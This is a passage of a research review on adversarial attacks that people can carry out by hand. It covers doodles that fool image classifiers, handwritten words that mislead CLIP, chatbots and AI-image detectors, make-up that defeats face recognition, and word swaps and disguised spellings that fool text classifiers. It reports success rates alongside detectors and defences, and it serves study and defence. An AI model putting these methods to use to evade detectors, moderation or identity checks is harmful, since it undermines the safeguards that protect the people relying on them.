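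People copied three curves at least as successfully as one, so adding a curve or two need not make copying less reliable. This does not contradict the result for adversarial tags, where success declined with eight lines or more.

To see why some copies failed, Nara and Matsui used a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the label. In many of the failures, the copy shifted this influence to a different part of the picture than the computed doodle did. In one successful case, a photograph of a crab, the curves covered the area that had supported the correct label, which left one of the crab's legs as the main influence. The leg resembled an ant's leg, and the classifier labeled the picture "ant".

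An attacker without access to the model would succeed much less often. Only 24% of the three-curve copies that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled ViT-B/32, and 20% of those that fooled ViT-B/32 also fooled ResNet-50. Without the allowance for drawing errors, these rates were 13% and 11%.

### From a computed doodle to a rule in words

Nara and Matsui noticed patterns in the doodles that they could describe in a sentence. If someone draws three small circles on a picture of a helicopter, ResNet-50 labels it an aeroplane. One curve on a leopard's body changes the label to mayfly, and one line on a wrench changes it to umbrella.

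They then drew similar marks on other pictures of helicopters, leopards and wrenches. They had no computed plan for these pictures, so they chose where to put the marks themselves. The new drawings also fooled the classifier. Someone who knows the rule can predict the wrong label and so make a targeted attack, at least for that pair of classes.

This is a step towards human design, but the program still did the hardest part, discovering that three circles matter. People could then use the idea without running the program again or knowing anything about the model's internals. They could pass the rule on by word of mouth, whereas an attacker who uses adversarial tags needs a new computation for each picture.

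The paper shows only a few examples for each rule. It does not report how many new pictures the researchers tried or how often the rules failed, so there is no success rate to compare with the 84% for copies. The researchers also chose the rules after seeing the results, and probably picked clear cases. To measure a rule's reliability, someone would have to write it down first, give it to people who had not seen the original doodle, and count how often they succeeded on new pictures.

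### Can people guess the machine's wrong label?

To design an attack without a program, a person would need some idea of how a classifier responds to unusual images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested a related ability by showing people program-made adversarial images and asking them to guess the label the classifier had given.

The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had labeled as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, people chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

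Seven more experiments varied the images and the task. The percentages below are the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, and the share of images on which people did so.

| Images | What people chose | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
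| The same patterns | One of 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| The same patterns | Answer to "What is this?", from 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images resembling television static | The image that fits a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | The wrong digit the machine saw | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with noise in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 textured 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

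About 200 people took part in each experiment except the last, which had 400. The consistent results across such different images are good evidence that people can partly see what the machine responds to. But "better than chance" is a weak standard, since a person who chose correctly between two labels 55% of the time would meet it.

The results are also limited as evidence about attackers, because participants always had a list of possible answers. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily name the machine's label without one. They also did not test images with invisible changes, where they expect people to fail, but this matters less for drawing because anything a person draws is visible.

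More importantly, people in these experiments judged finished images, whereas an attacker has to start from a label and make an image that produces it. The experiment with television static comes closest. People started from a label, but they only had to choose among eight images. Their accuracy rose as they went along, which suggests practice might help.

Zhou and Firestone conjecture that an adversarial image will tend to look to people like the machine's wrong label if the noise is visible, if it keeps working across changes of viewpoint and across models, and if the machine recognises ordinary pictures about as well as people do. The doodles are visible but mostly fail on a second model, so the conjecture makes no prediction about them. Few people would guess that a curve drawn on a leopard makes the machine label it a mayfly.

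### Writing the wrong answer on a note

Anyone who can write can exploit a weakness in some image models. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. To classify a picture, a user gives it a list of labels. CLIP converts the picture and each label into embeddings and picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's.

CLIP also learned to read from this training, so a photograph of the written word "taxi" has an embedding close to that of the label "taxi", much as a photograph of a taxi does. When a photograph shows both a clock and a note with the word "taxi", the word may influence the embedding more than the clock does. In one example with the labels "clock" and "taxi", a model of this kind gave "taxi" 87.6%.

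Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) introduced such typographic attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, while studying the inside of CLIP. They had found individual units that responded to a concept in any form. One responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was using text to classify images and suggested trying to exploit this.

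The best-known example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes, is an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod", which CLIP identified as an iPod. CLIP also identified a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture had several dollar signs on it. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, notes that the attack "requires no more technology than pen and paper".

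The attack is targeted because the attacker writes the label he wants the system to give. He doesn't need gradients, scores or a copy of the model, but he does have to know or guess which labels the system uses, since writing "iPod" won't work if all the labels are kinds of fruit. Unlike the person who copies a tag, he designs the input himself and also carries out the attack.

### How often handwritten words work

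The early examples were demonstrations that did not include a success rate. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports one, based on 1,162 photographs of everyday objects. Nine people took the photographs with their own phones in homes, shops and streets. Next to each object they put a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase that they had written by hand. No one searched for words that would fool a particular model.

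The researchers made two more versions of each photograph. In one they covered the writing with the colour of the note, and in the other they replaced it with typed text. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. The table shows how often some of the models correctly chose the object.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
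| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

CLIP and SigLIP compare pictures with labels, while the other models are chatbots that can answer questions about pictures. When there are only two possible answers, nearly every error is a success for the attacker. This version of CLIP therefore chose the handwritten word about two thirds of the time, while GPT-4o chose it about 3% of the time.

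Across 99 CLIP-like models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and typed words by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues emphasise how similar the two effects are, and typed words usually worked where handwritten ones had. Still, the ten-point difference suggests that tests with typed text somewhat overstate how well handwriting works on these models. For most of the chatbots in the table, handwritten and typed words differed little in effect.

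Larger notes were more effective. Training data also mattered, as versions of one CLIP design that differed only in their training data scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. The chatbots with larger language models tended to do better.

The two-choice test probably makes the attack look easier than it would be in some uses. It gives the written word as a possible answer, whereas a chatbot describing a scene freely might just mention a clock with a note beside it. Westerhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple prompts and tested only English words.

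### Newer models and better-chosen words

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four other models on the same handwritten notes. GPT-4.1-mini chose the object in 99.1% of cases, LLaVA-OneVision in 92.9%, Qwen2.5-VL in 89.7% and InternVL3.5 in 78.7%. A single unrelated word on a note now rarely fools the best of these models, although it still works against some. All the chatbots in both studies were released in 2025 or earlier.

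The models did far worse on a set of pictures with misleading text that another AI model had written to suit each image. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell to 54.8%, and the other three scored between 4.5% and 17.1%. The two sets contain different pictures and questions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, well-chosen words on a sticky note could probably mislead the models more than the tested notes did. A person could copy a model's text onto a note, or perhaps think of something equally misleading, but Lu and colleagues tested neither.

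They also tested whether the look of the text or its meaning lowers accuracy. Two of the models had an average accuracy of 57.1% on 600 attacked pictures. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised this only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures without an attack.

An attack that uses a written word is much easier to carry out than one that uses a drawing. Small errors in the position of a line can ruin an adversarial tag, but untidy handwriting hardly matters as long as the model can read it. Anyone who can write can therefore carry out the attack and copy it onto new objects.

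The QuISE defence uses this finding. It looks for text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture. With this defence, the four models chose the object in 95.6% to 99.7% of the handwritten cases. But people often want a model to read the text in a picture, and on tests that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept only about 80% of its usual score.

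CLIP is still in use, so its weakness still matters. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines the attack on a household robot that relies on CLIP, using physical stickers with misleading words. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes a defence that intervenes on the parts of the model that let written text influence the result.

### Hand-drawn marks and tests for machine origin

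Neither Khachaturov and colleagues nor Nara and Matsui tested the drawings on a detector of machine-made content, so their studies are evidence of what people can produce, not of whether the drawings would evade detection. The tests on handwritten notes did not use a detector either, and measured only the model's answer.

A detector would probably not flag the photograph of a clock beside a handwritten note, because it is an ordinary photograph with no digital alteration to find. The same is true of the cup and the tape. The outcome for the doodles is less certain. People drew them in image editors, so a detector that looks for edited pixels might flag them, but it would then also flag innocent pictures on which someone had drawn an arrow or a moustache. These predictions need testing, since the history of image detectors gives little reason to trust predictions about what they respond to.

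Written words can also mislead detectors of AI-generated images, some of which are vision-language models. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that text labelling a picture as real or AI-generated can change the detector's verdict in either direction. The study tested open-weight models, commercial models and specialised detectors. The attack generally worked better on models in their reasoning modes.

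The attack succeeded much more often when the text was easier to see. In one set of tests, almost transparent text succeeded 12.5% of the time and almost opaque text 34.3%. Enlarging the text raised the rate from 22.7% to 36.6%. The text was overlaid digitally rather than handwritten, so a test for digital editing might still catch it. If the same claim worked when someone wrote it on a card and photographed it with the scene, a detector could judge a real photograph artificial, and there would be no digital editing to reveal the attack.

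## Make-up against face recognition

A person can use make-up to change how their face looks before a camera photographs it, either to avoid recognition (an untargeted attack) or to pass as a particular person (a targeted attack). In the untargeted attacks that researchers have studied, a program planned the make-up. The best evidence on targeted attacks comes from make-up artists who were copying celebrities for an audience.

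### Comparing faces and looking for fakes

A face recognition system finds the face in a picture, aligns it and crops it. A neural network f then turns the cropped picture into an embedding, as speaker models do with a voice. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, describe a common way to train such a network, with sets of three photographs: an anchor a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. Training adjusts the network until, as far as possible,

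‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α ≤ ‖f(a) − f(n)‖².

Two pictures of one person are then closer together than pictures of two different people, by at least the margin α. A passport gate checks a traveller against one stored photograph, while a surveillance system compares each passer-by with everyone on a watch list.

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a face recognition system with what is in front of its camera. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (2025) lists printed photographs, pictures and videos on screens, masks, accessories, false or natural facial hair, and make-up. Presentation attack detection is the face counterpart of spoofing detection for speech. *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues, 2017) reports that detectors at the time relied on blinking, mouth movements and changes of expression, or on image texture. Some systems add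 sensors that measure how a surface reflects different wavelengths, which distinguishes skin from most artificial materials, even silicone.

Someone wearing make-up blinks and moves like anyone else, and much of what the camera sees is still a real face. Chen and colleagues concluded that none of the existing methods was viable for detecting impersonation with make-up. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020) adds that a printed photograph or a silicone mask in front of the camera is itself a sign of an attack, but make-up is not, because many honest users wear it every day.

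### A program chooses where the make-up goes

Guetta and colleagues tested whether everyday make-up could hide people from a surveillance system. They put ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, on its watch list. The attack was a black-box one, so they planned the make-up on a different model, FaceNet, and hoped that it would also work on the target, a version of the widely used ArcFace. They prepared each person's make-up in three steps:

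1. A program calculates which parts of the face would most help to move the person's embedding away from their other photographs and towards a stranger's. It displays the result as a heatmap.
2. The researchers add make-up to the most important region of a photograph, using an ordinary virtual make-up tool. They allow only everyday colours and techniques, such as eyeshadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows.
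3. FaceNet compares the new picture with the person's other photographs. If it still recognises them, the process starts again.

A make-up artist then copied the finished picture onto the person's face. The program selected the regions and determined when to stop, while people chose and applied the cosmetics.

Each participant walked three times along a corridor with two cameras, once without make-up, once with the computed make-up, and once with random make-up of similar or greater intensity. The table shows how often the system recognised the person, as a share of the frames with a detected face.

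| Make-up | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Random | 31.7% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
| Computed | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Random make-up lowered the recognition rate by 14 percentage points and computed make-up lowered it by 46, so about 30% of the reduction was possible without the computation. The effect of random make-up also varied widely between people. The system's recognition rate for one woman fell from 35% of frames to 4%, but the rate rose slightly for at least three other people.

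The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the heatmap, because Guetta and colleagues revised the computed make-up until FaceNet failed but didn't revise the random make-up this way. A person who tested several looks on a free face model might do much better than random, but the researchers did not test this.

The recognition rate without make-up was only 47.6%, but the surveillance system needed just seven recognised frames to raise an alert. Judging by the published percentages, a walk produced roughly 100 usable frames, and the system recognised only one or two of them when the person wore the computed make-up. The experiment included no presentation attack detector. The paper also reports no test of whether observers noticed the make-up, although the main advantage claimed for make-up over printed glasses and hats is that it looks natural.

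### Painted stripes on newer models

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of the attack. The researchers looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that would hide anyone. Their program adjusts the pattern's width, angle and colours to make painted and unpainted pictures of the same face less similar. Three painters then applied the patterns by hand to 20 people, which took 5 to 10 minutes each. The researchers took 1,120 photographs and measured how accurately ten face recognition models matched pictures of the same person.

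| Face model | No paint | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The random pattern produced about a quarter of the average effect, close to the share in the corridor experiment. The three transformers, TransFace, EdgeFace and SwinFace, are a newer design than the other networks and stayed above 90%. Size alone does not explain which of the older designs held up, since the smallest IResNet (not in the table) scored 97.2%.

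IResNet100 recognised 95% of the painted faces, whereas the similar network that Guetta and colleagues attacked recognised people in 1.2% of frames. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took sharp, evenly lit photographs and used the same pattern on everyone, while Guetta and colleagues filmed people walking and tailored the make-up to each face. The 1.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a passport gate, where the traveller stands still in good light.

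Simulation was even worse at predicting how the make-up would work on real faces. Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to apply the best pattern to photographs. The ten models' average accuracy fell to 26% on these images, but was 80% on real painted faces. Several participants also reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, but the paper gives no count.

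### Artists who copy another face

Impersonation requires more control than hiding, because the new face has to resemble a specific person's. Chen and colleagues collected 107 transformations from YouTube tutorials in which women made themselves up as celebrities. They used foundation to match the target's complexion, dark powder to suggest hollows, and bright cream for prominent bones. They then redrew the outlines of the lips and eyes, and some painted on a beard. An ordinary photograph records shading rather than depth, which probably helps painted contours mislead both face models and people.

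Chen and colleagues stress that the artists were trying to convince human viewers, not to deceive a face recognition system. But the make-up generally raised the artists' similarity to their target celebrities on both systems in the study. The researchers also mixed the targets' pictures with 13,120 others and ranked them all by similarity to each artist. Make-up moved one target from 1,880th place to first, but moved another from first to 13th. The researchers had chosen the photographs of the targets that looked most like the made-up artists, which favoured the attack.

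Rathgeb and colleagues later used these pictures to measure how often a commercial system accepted the impersonations. In *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement with 54 new impersonations by artists who seemed highly skilled. Both teams set the match threshold by the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

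| False match rate | YouTube tutorials, commercial system | Skilled artists, commercial system | Skilled artists, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| 0.01% | 2.1% | 53.7% | 37.3% |
| 0.001% | 0% | 20.4% | 9.8% |

The EU's border agency, Frontex, recommends a false match rate of 0.1% for several uses. At that setting, an ordinary stranger has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a given person, while the skilled artists matched their targets about two-thirds of the time. Drozdowski and colleagues attribute this to skill. The artists' faces were not unusually similar to their targets' before they applied make-up, and some artists matched a target of the other sex or of a very different age.

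However, the 69% success rate comes from favourable examples, because artists tend to publish their best work and the researchers then picked sharp, frontal pictures from it. The set contains only seven pictures of artists without make-up, so a handful of people may account for all 54 impersonations. The photographs of the targets came from the artists' own posts, so in many cases the artist had probably copied the same picture that the system used for comparison. Matching a passport photograph that the artist had not seen would be harder.

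Neither collection describes an artist consulting a face model, so people designed and carried out these impersonations themselves. They had more success than the vocal mimics. One reason may be that make-up can cover a feature and replace it with a painted one, whereas a mimic cannot cover his vocal tract. The pictures are not strictly adversarial inputs, because the artists did not intend to mislead a machine, but someone who did could use the same skills. Drozdowski and colleagues mention one deliberate case, in which a female researcher used make-up to impersonate a man in a 2013 spoofing contest.

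### Comparison with a trusted photograph

To detect impersonation rather than make-up in general, Rathgeb and colleagues compare the new photograph with the stored one of the person whom the user claims to be. Their detector calculates

d = f(new photograph) − f(trusted photograph)

and passes the difference to a classifier trained on genuine users and attacks. Since they had too few real attacks for training, they made 3,290 artificial ones by warping a face towards the target's shape and then digitally transferring the target's make-up to it.

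They tested the detector and simpler methods on the YouTube impersonations. The last column shows the share of honest users wrongly flagged as attackers when the threshold lets through 5% of attacks.

| What the detector uses | EER | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph only, ArcFace embedding | 38.8% | 90.1% |
| Difference in skin texture | 33.8% | 97.9% |
| Difference in the positions of facial features | 16.4% | 29.8% |
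| Difference in FaceNet embeddings | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Difference in ArcFace embeddings | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The trusted photograph makes a very large difference, but the commercial face recognition system would have rejected most of these attacks without a detector. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it accepted only 27 of the 428 attempts. The other 401 were poor likenesses, and the detector may have flagged many of them simply because the two pictures showed different people.

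An EER of 0.7% corresponds to three missed attacks out of 428. If all three were among the 27 that the system accepted, the detector missed 11% of those 27. Even then, only three of the 428 attacks would have passed both the system and the detector, so the combination worked well on these artists. Drozdowski and colleagues did not run a detector on their more convincing set, where a good impersonation would leave a smaller difference to detect.

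The method also needs a claimed identity. A person on a watch list who walks past a camera does not claim one, so the system cannot select which stored photograph to use. Comparing the disguised face with all of them would be ordinary face recognition, which the disguise was meant to defeat.

### Detectors that see only the new photograph

Other researchers have trained make-up detectors that don't need a reference picture. The detector in *Detection of Age-Induced Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Kotwal, Mostaani and Marcel, 2019) looks for make-up that imitates ageing. Rathgeb and colleagues note that it also did well on pictures of people who wore make-up to look better, and suspect that it detects many kinds of make-up. At a passport gate, such a detector would mistake people wearing ordinary make-up for impostors.

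*Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a newer detector trained on 853 pictures of realistic disguises, some with latex or silicone parts, and 719 pictures of undisguised faces. One network examines the whole face and estimates which regions matter most. Seven smaller networks then examine the forehead, eyes, cheeks, nose, and mouth and chin separately, and a final classifier combines their results, giving more weight to the important regions.

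In tests on people who were not in the training data, the detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.8%. At its normal setting, it missed 6.8% of the disguises and flagged 11.1% of the undisguised faces. An older detector trained on the same data had an EER of 15.2%. The new detector did far better on SiW-Mv2, a public collection of spoofing videos, with an average error of 0% for impersonation make-up and 1.3% for cosmetics. However, it had trained on the same kinds of attack, and Taraghi and colleagues say that existing collections often contain exaggerated make-up.

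The 9.8% may also be optimistic. The disguises came from web searches and make-up artists' Instagram pages, while many of the undisguised faces came from Flickr and existing research collections. The detector could have learned differences in lighting, editing or image quality between these sources. The researchers did not measure how many of the disguises would fool a face recognition system, so the missed 6.8% may include many that pose no threat.

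### What stricter settings cost people who wear make-up

If the rate of 11.1% held at an airport, the detector would stop 1,110 of every 10,000 honest travellers. The burden would probably not fall evenly, but Taraghi and colleagues do not report a separate rate for undisguised people who wear everyday make-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of travellers wear make-up and that a detector flags 25% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The overall rate would be

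0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 2% = 11.2%,

which conceals the fact that a quarter of the people wearing make-up have to prove who they are by other means. Rathgeb and colleagues describe make-up as a daily necessity for many women, so a rule that travellers must remove it would burden them far more than most men.

Making the face match stricter instead of using a detector has a similar drawback. Drozdowski and colleagues tested this on 366 pictures of 33 people in ordinary make-up. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the two systems failed to recognise 0.5% and 1.1% of the pictures. Tightening the rate to 0.001% reduced the skilled artists' success from 69% to between 10% and 20%, but the systems then rejected more than 7% of the pictures with ordinary make-up, compared with about 0.5% or less of normal pictures without it.

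Using a trusted photograph gives a better trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. The detector of Rathgeb and colleagues flagged only 0.4% of genuine pictures and missed 5% of attacks. Some of the genuine pictures showed people in make-up, but the researchers acknowledge that the pairs from YouTube varied very little. A traveller with a passport photograph up to ten years old and make-up that changes every week would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues suggest polarimetric thermal cameras, which record heat radiation, because cosmetic paints barely affect them. A gate with such a camera might recognise travellers without their having to remove make-up, but it would need new hardware.

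## Words changed by people and words changed by programs

Readers can see every changed word in a text, whereas changes to a photograph can be too small for anyone to notice. Attacks on text classifiers therefore aim to keep the meaning while changing the label the classifier assigns. Most of the experiments on whole words use models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Because there are only two labels, any wrong label is the one the attacker wants, so every successful attack is also targeted.

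### Swapping words until the label changes

A typical word-substitution program works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's confidence changes.
2. Starting with the most influential word, try synonyms and keep the one that most lowers the confidence in the correct label.
3. Move on to the next word, and stop when the label changes.

This is a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's scores.

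Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) give a short example in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. RoBERTa, a language model the researchers had trained to classify reviews, labelled the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. An attack program called PWWS then replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled the changed review negative with 56.3% confidence.

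Both replacements are synonyms in some sense, since a smart reply can be impertinent and a sweet smell is odoriferous, but no reviewer would describe a romantic comedy this way. The program changed the label, but it preserved the meaning poorly.

### A detector built on a habit of programs

"Impertinent" and "odoriferous" are also much rarer than the words they replaced, and Mozes and colleagues found that this is typical. They measured a word's frequency as the natural logarithm of the number of times it occurred in the classifier's training data. In attacks on reviews from the film website IMDb, the words that a program called Genetic replaced had an average log frequency of 6.5, and their substitutes had an average of 3.7. This makes the substitutes about 16 times rarer (e²·⁸ ≈ 16).

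The researchers' detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), reverses this habit. It takes every word in a text X whose log frequency is below a threshold δ and looks for a more common word with a similar meaning. If there are several, it uses the most common one. The result is a second text, X′. If y is the label that the classifier gave to X, the detector flags X as an attack when

confidence in y for X − confidence in y for X′ > γ.

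In the example, FGWS changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". The classifier's confidence in "negative" fell from 56.3% to about 0.1%, a drop of 56 percentage points. The researchers set γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unaltered reviews in a trial set.

FGWS was tested on IMDb reviews and on SST-2, a collection of much shorter review sentences. The table shows how many successful attacks on RoBERTa it caught.

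| Attack program | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Random words, most effective synonyms | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| Unaltered texts flagged (FRR) | 9.3% | 11.4% |

The best result, 92.0%, is for a simple attack that the researchers had also used to choose δ. Against the two published attacks, Genetic and PWWS, the false acceptance rate was 19% to 24% on the long reviews and 34% to 43% on the short ones. In a later test in *RedHerring Attack* (2025), FGWS classified 80% to 90% of texts correctly on several datasets, so the original results seem to hold up.

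FGWS tests for machine origin only in a weak sense, because it looks for the rare words that programs known at the time tended to substitute. (Perplexity filters instead measure how unpredictable a text is to a language model.) A program that avoided rare words might escape FGWS. However, when Mozes and colleagues briefly tried restricting the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became substantially weaker because they had fewer words to choose from. This gives some protection against programs, but a person who finds substitutes by thinking about the sentence may not need rare words.

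### Crowd workers against four programs

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave people the same task in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They recruited 43 crowd workers in Canada, the US and the UK, who first practised on three easier tasks. The workers then had to make RoBERTa mislabel existing IMDb reviews by replacing individual words, without adding or deleting any, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact.

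After every change, a worker saw the classifier's new label and confidence. The web page also coloured each word by its influence on the classifier. Each worker got four reviews and had to submit at least 15 versions of each before moving on. The researchers kept 170 reviews and ran four attack programs on them.

A separate group of people, who did not know the original labels, then rated the altered reviews for sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales. The sentiment rating matters because the easiest way to change the classifier's label is to change the opinion in the review. If readers agree with the new label, the classifier is right and the attack has failed.

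| Attacker | Label changed | Sentiment kept, of those | Both, of all reviews | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average sentiment rating was at the exact midpoint of the scale.

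People changed the label more often than two of the four programs did, but they came last when the text also had to keep its meaning. They produced a valid attack on a little over a quarter of the reviews, compared with about nine in ten for TextFooler. Researchers with experience in language processing changed the label even less often than the crowd workers did.

Much of the difficulty came from the restriction to single words. In a practice task where workers could write an adversarial review from scratch, the classifier mislabelled 80% of the reviews. In another, where workers could swap words in existing reviews without regard to meaning or grammar, it mislabelled 86%. The first task is closer to what most real attackers face, since few of them have to preserve someone else's sentence word for word.

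People needed far fewer queries than the programs, which is an advantage against a service that limits attempts. But the figure of 10.9 excludes the queries used to colour the words. Colouring takes about one query per word, so a 200-word review would add roughly 200, bringing the total close to BAE's 293. It is unclear how much the workers relied on the colours. People were also slow, taking 111 minutes on average for the four reviews, partly because they had to submit so many versions.

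The researchers also compared the naturalness ratings of successful texts that had kept their sentiment with those of the original reviews. The workers' changes lowered the rating by an average of 0.50 points, TextFooler's by 0.67, BAE's by 0.20 and SememePSO's by 0.17, while Genetic's texts scored 0.16 points higher than the originals. None of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant, but only about 50 of the human texts qualified for this comparison, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

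People had a clearer advantage over two of the programs in grammar. By a grammar checker's count, 35% of the workers' texts had more errors than the originals, compared with 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's. SememePSO did better than the workers, at 22%.

Keeping the sentiment is also a looser requirement than keeping the meaning. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", reversing the point of the sentence. Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. In another version, a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes". The classifier also labeled that version positive, and readers rated it as natural as the best of the programs' versions.

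### Would the detector catch the people's texts?

Neither the comparison nor a follow-up analysis of the same texts reports running FGWS on them, although the texts and the detector's code are public. The follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), does measure the drop in word frequency that FGWS relies on, in the texts that kept their sentiment. On average, the workers' substitutes were 0.6 log units less frequent than the words they replaced, or about 1.8 times rarer. The four programs' substitutes were 1.5 to 2.5 log units less frequent, or about 4 to 12 times rarer.

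(Genetic's substitutes were only about 4 times rarer here, compared with 16 times in the detector study. The comparison used a faster version of the program, and the follow-up left out texts that had lost their sentiment.)

The detector would therefore probably catch fewer of the human texts. "Simplest" and "amazes" are ordinary words, and a rule that replaces rare words might well leave them unchanged. But the workers' swaps had a standard deviation of 3.1 log units, about five times the average, so some introduced much rarer words. One such word can be enough for the detector to catch the text if the classifier's mistake depends on it.

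The follow-up also found that the workers chose substitutes closer in meaning to the original word than three of the programs did, and that they more often replaced words that express an opinion, such as "great". Replacing opinion words might explain why they so often changed the sentiment of the whole review. All of these findings come from one set of 170 film reviews, which in 2022 was the only collection of word-substitution attacks by people.

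Human readers can also act as a detector. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that readers suspected a computer had altered 60% of texts from attack programs, but also 21% of untouched originals. That is a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 40% and a false rejection rate (FRR) of 21%, which is too inaccurate for a filter. Still, many of the programs' texts look odd to people.

### Spellings collected from real users

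Unlike crowd workers, who are paid to attack a classifier, people on social media disguise words for their own reasons. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected these disguised spellings from about 18 million texts, including comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites, posts on Twitter, and search queries. They chose collections with a lot of abuse because they expected more disguised words there.

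Their program, ANTHRO, finds variants of a word by its sound. It gives each word a code that keeps the first letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. It treats look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same letter. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both get the code DI630, so the program stores them together. To find variants of a word, it looks up its code and keeps the spellings that differ from the word by at most a set number of letters.

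The method found more than 600,000 spellings. Not all are attempts to avoid moderation, because a sound code cannot distinguish a deliberate disguise from a typing error or letters repeated for emphasis. Capital letters also count as a difference, so "democRATs" is a separate entry from "democrats".

Le and colleagues then used the collection to try to make two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, label offensive texts as harmless. They had trained both to recognise toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. A program found the words that most influenced the classifier, tried the collected spellings of each, and kept the one that worked best. People had invented the spellings, and the program chose which to use and where.

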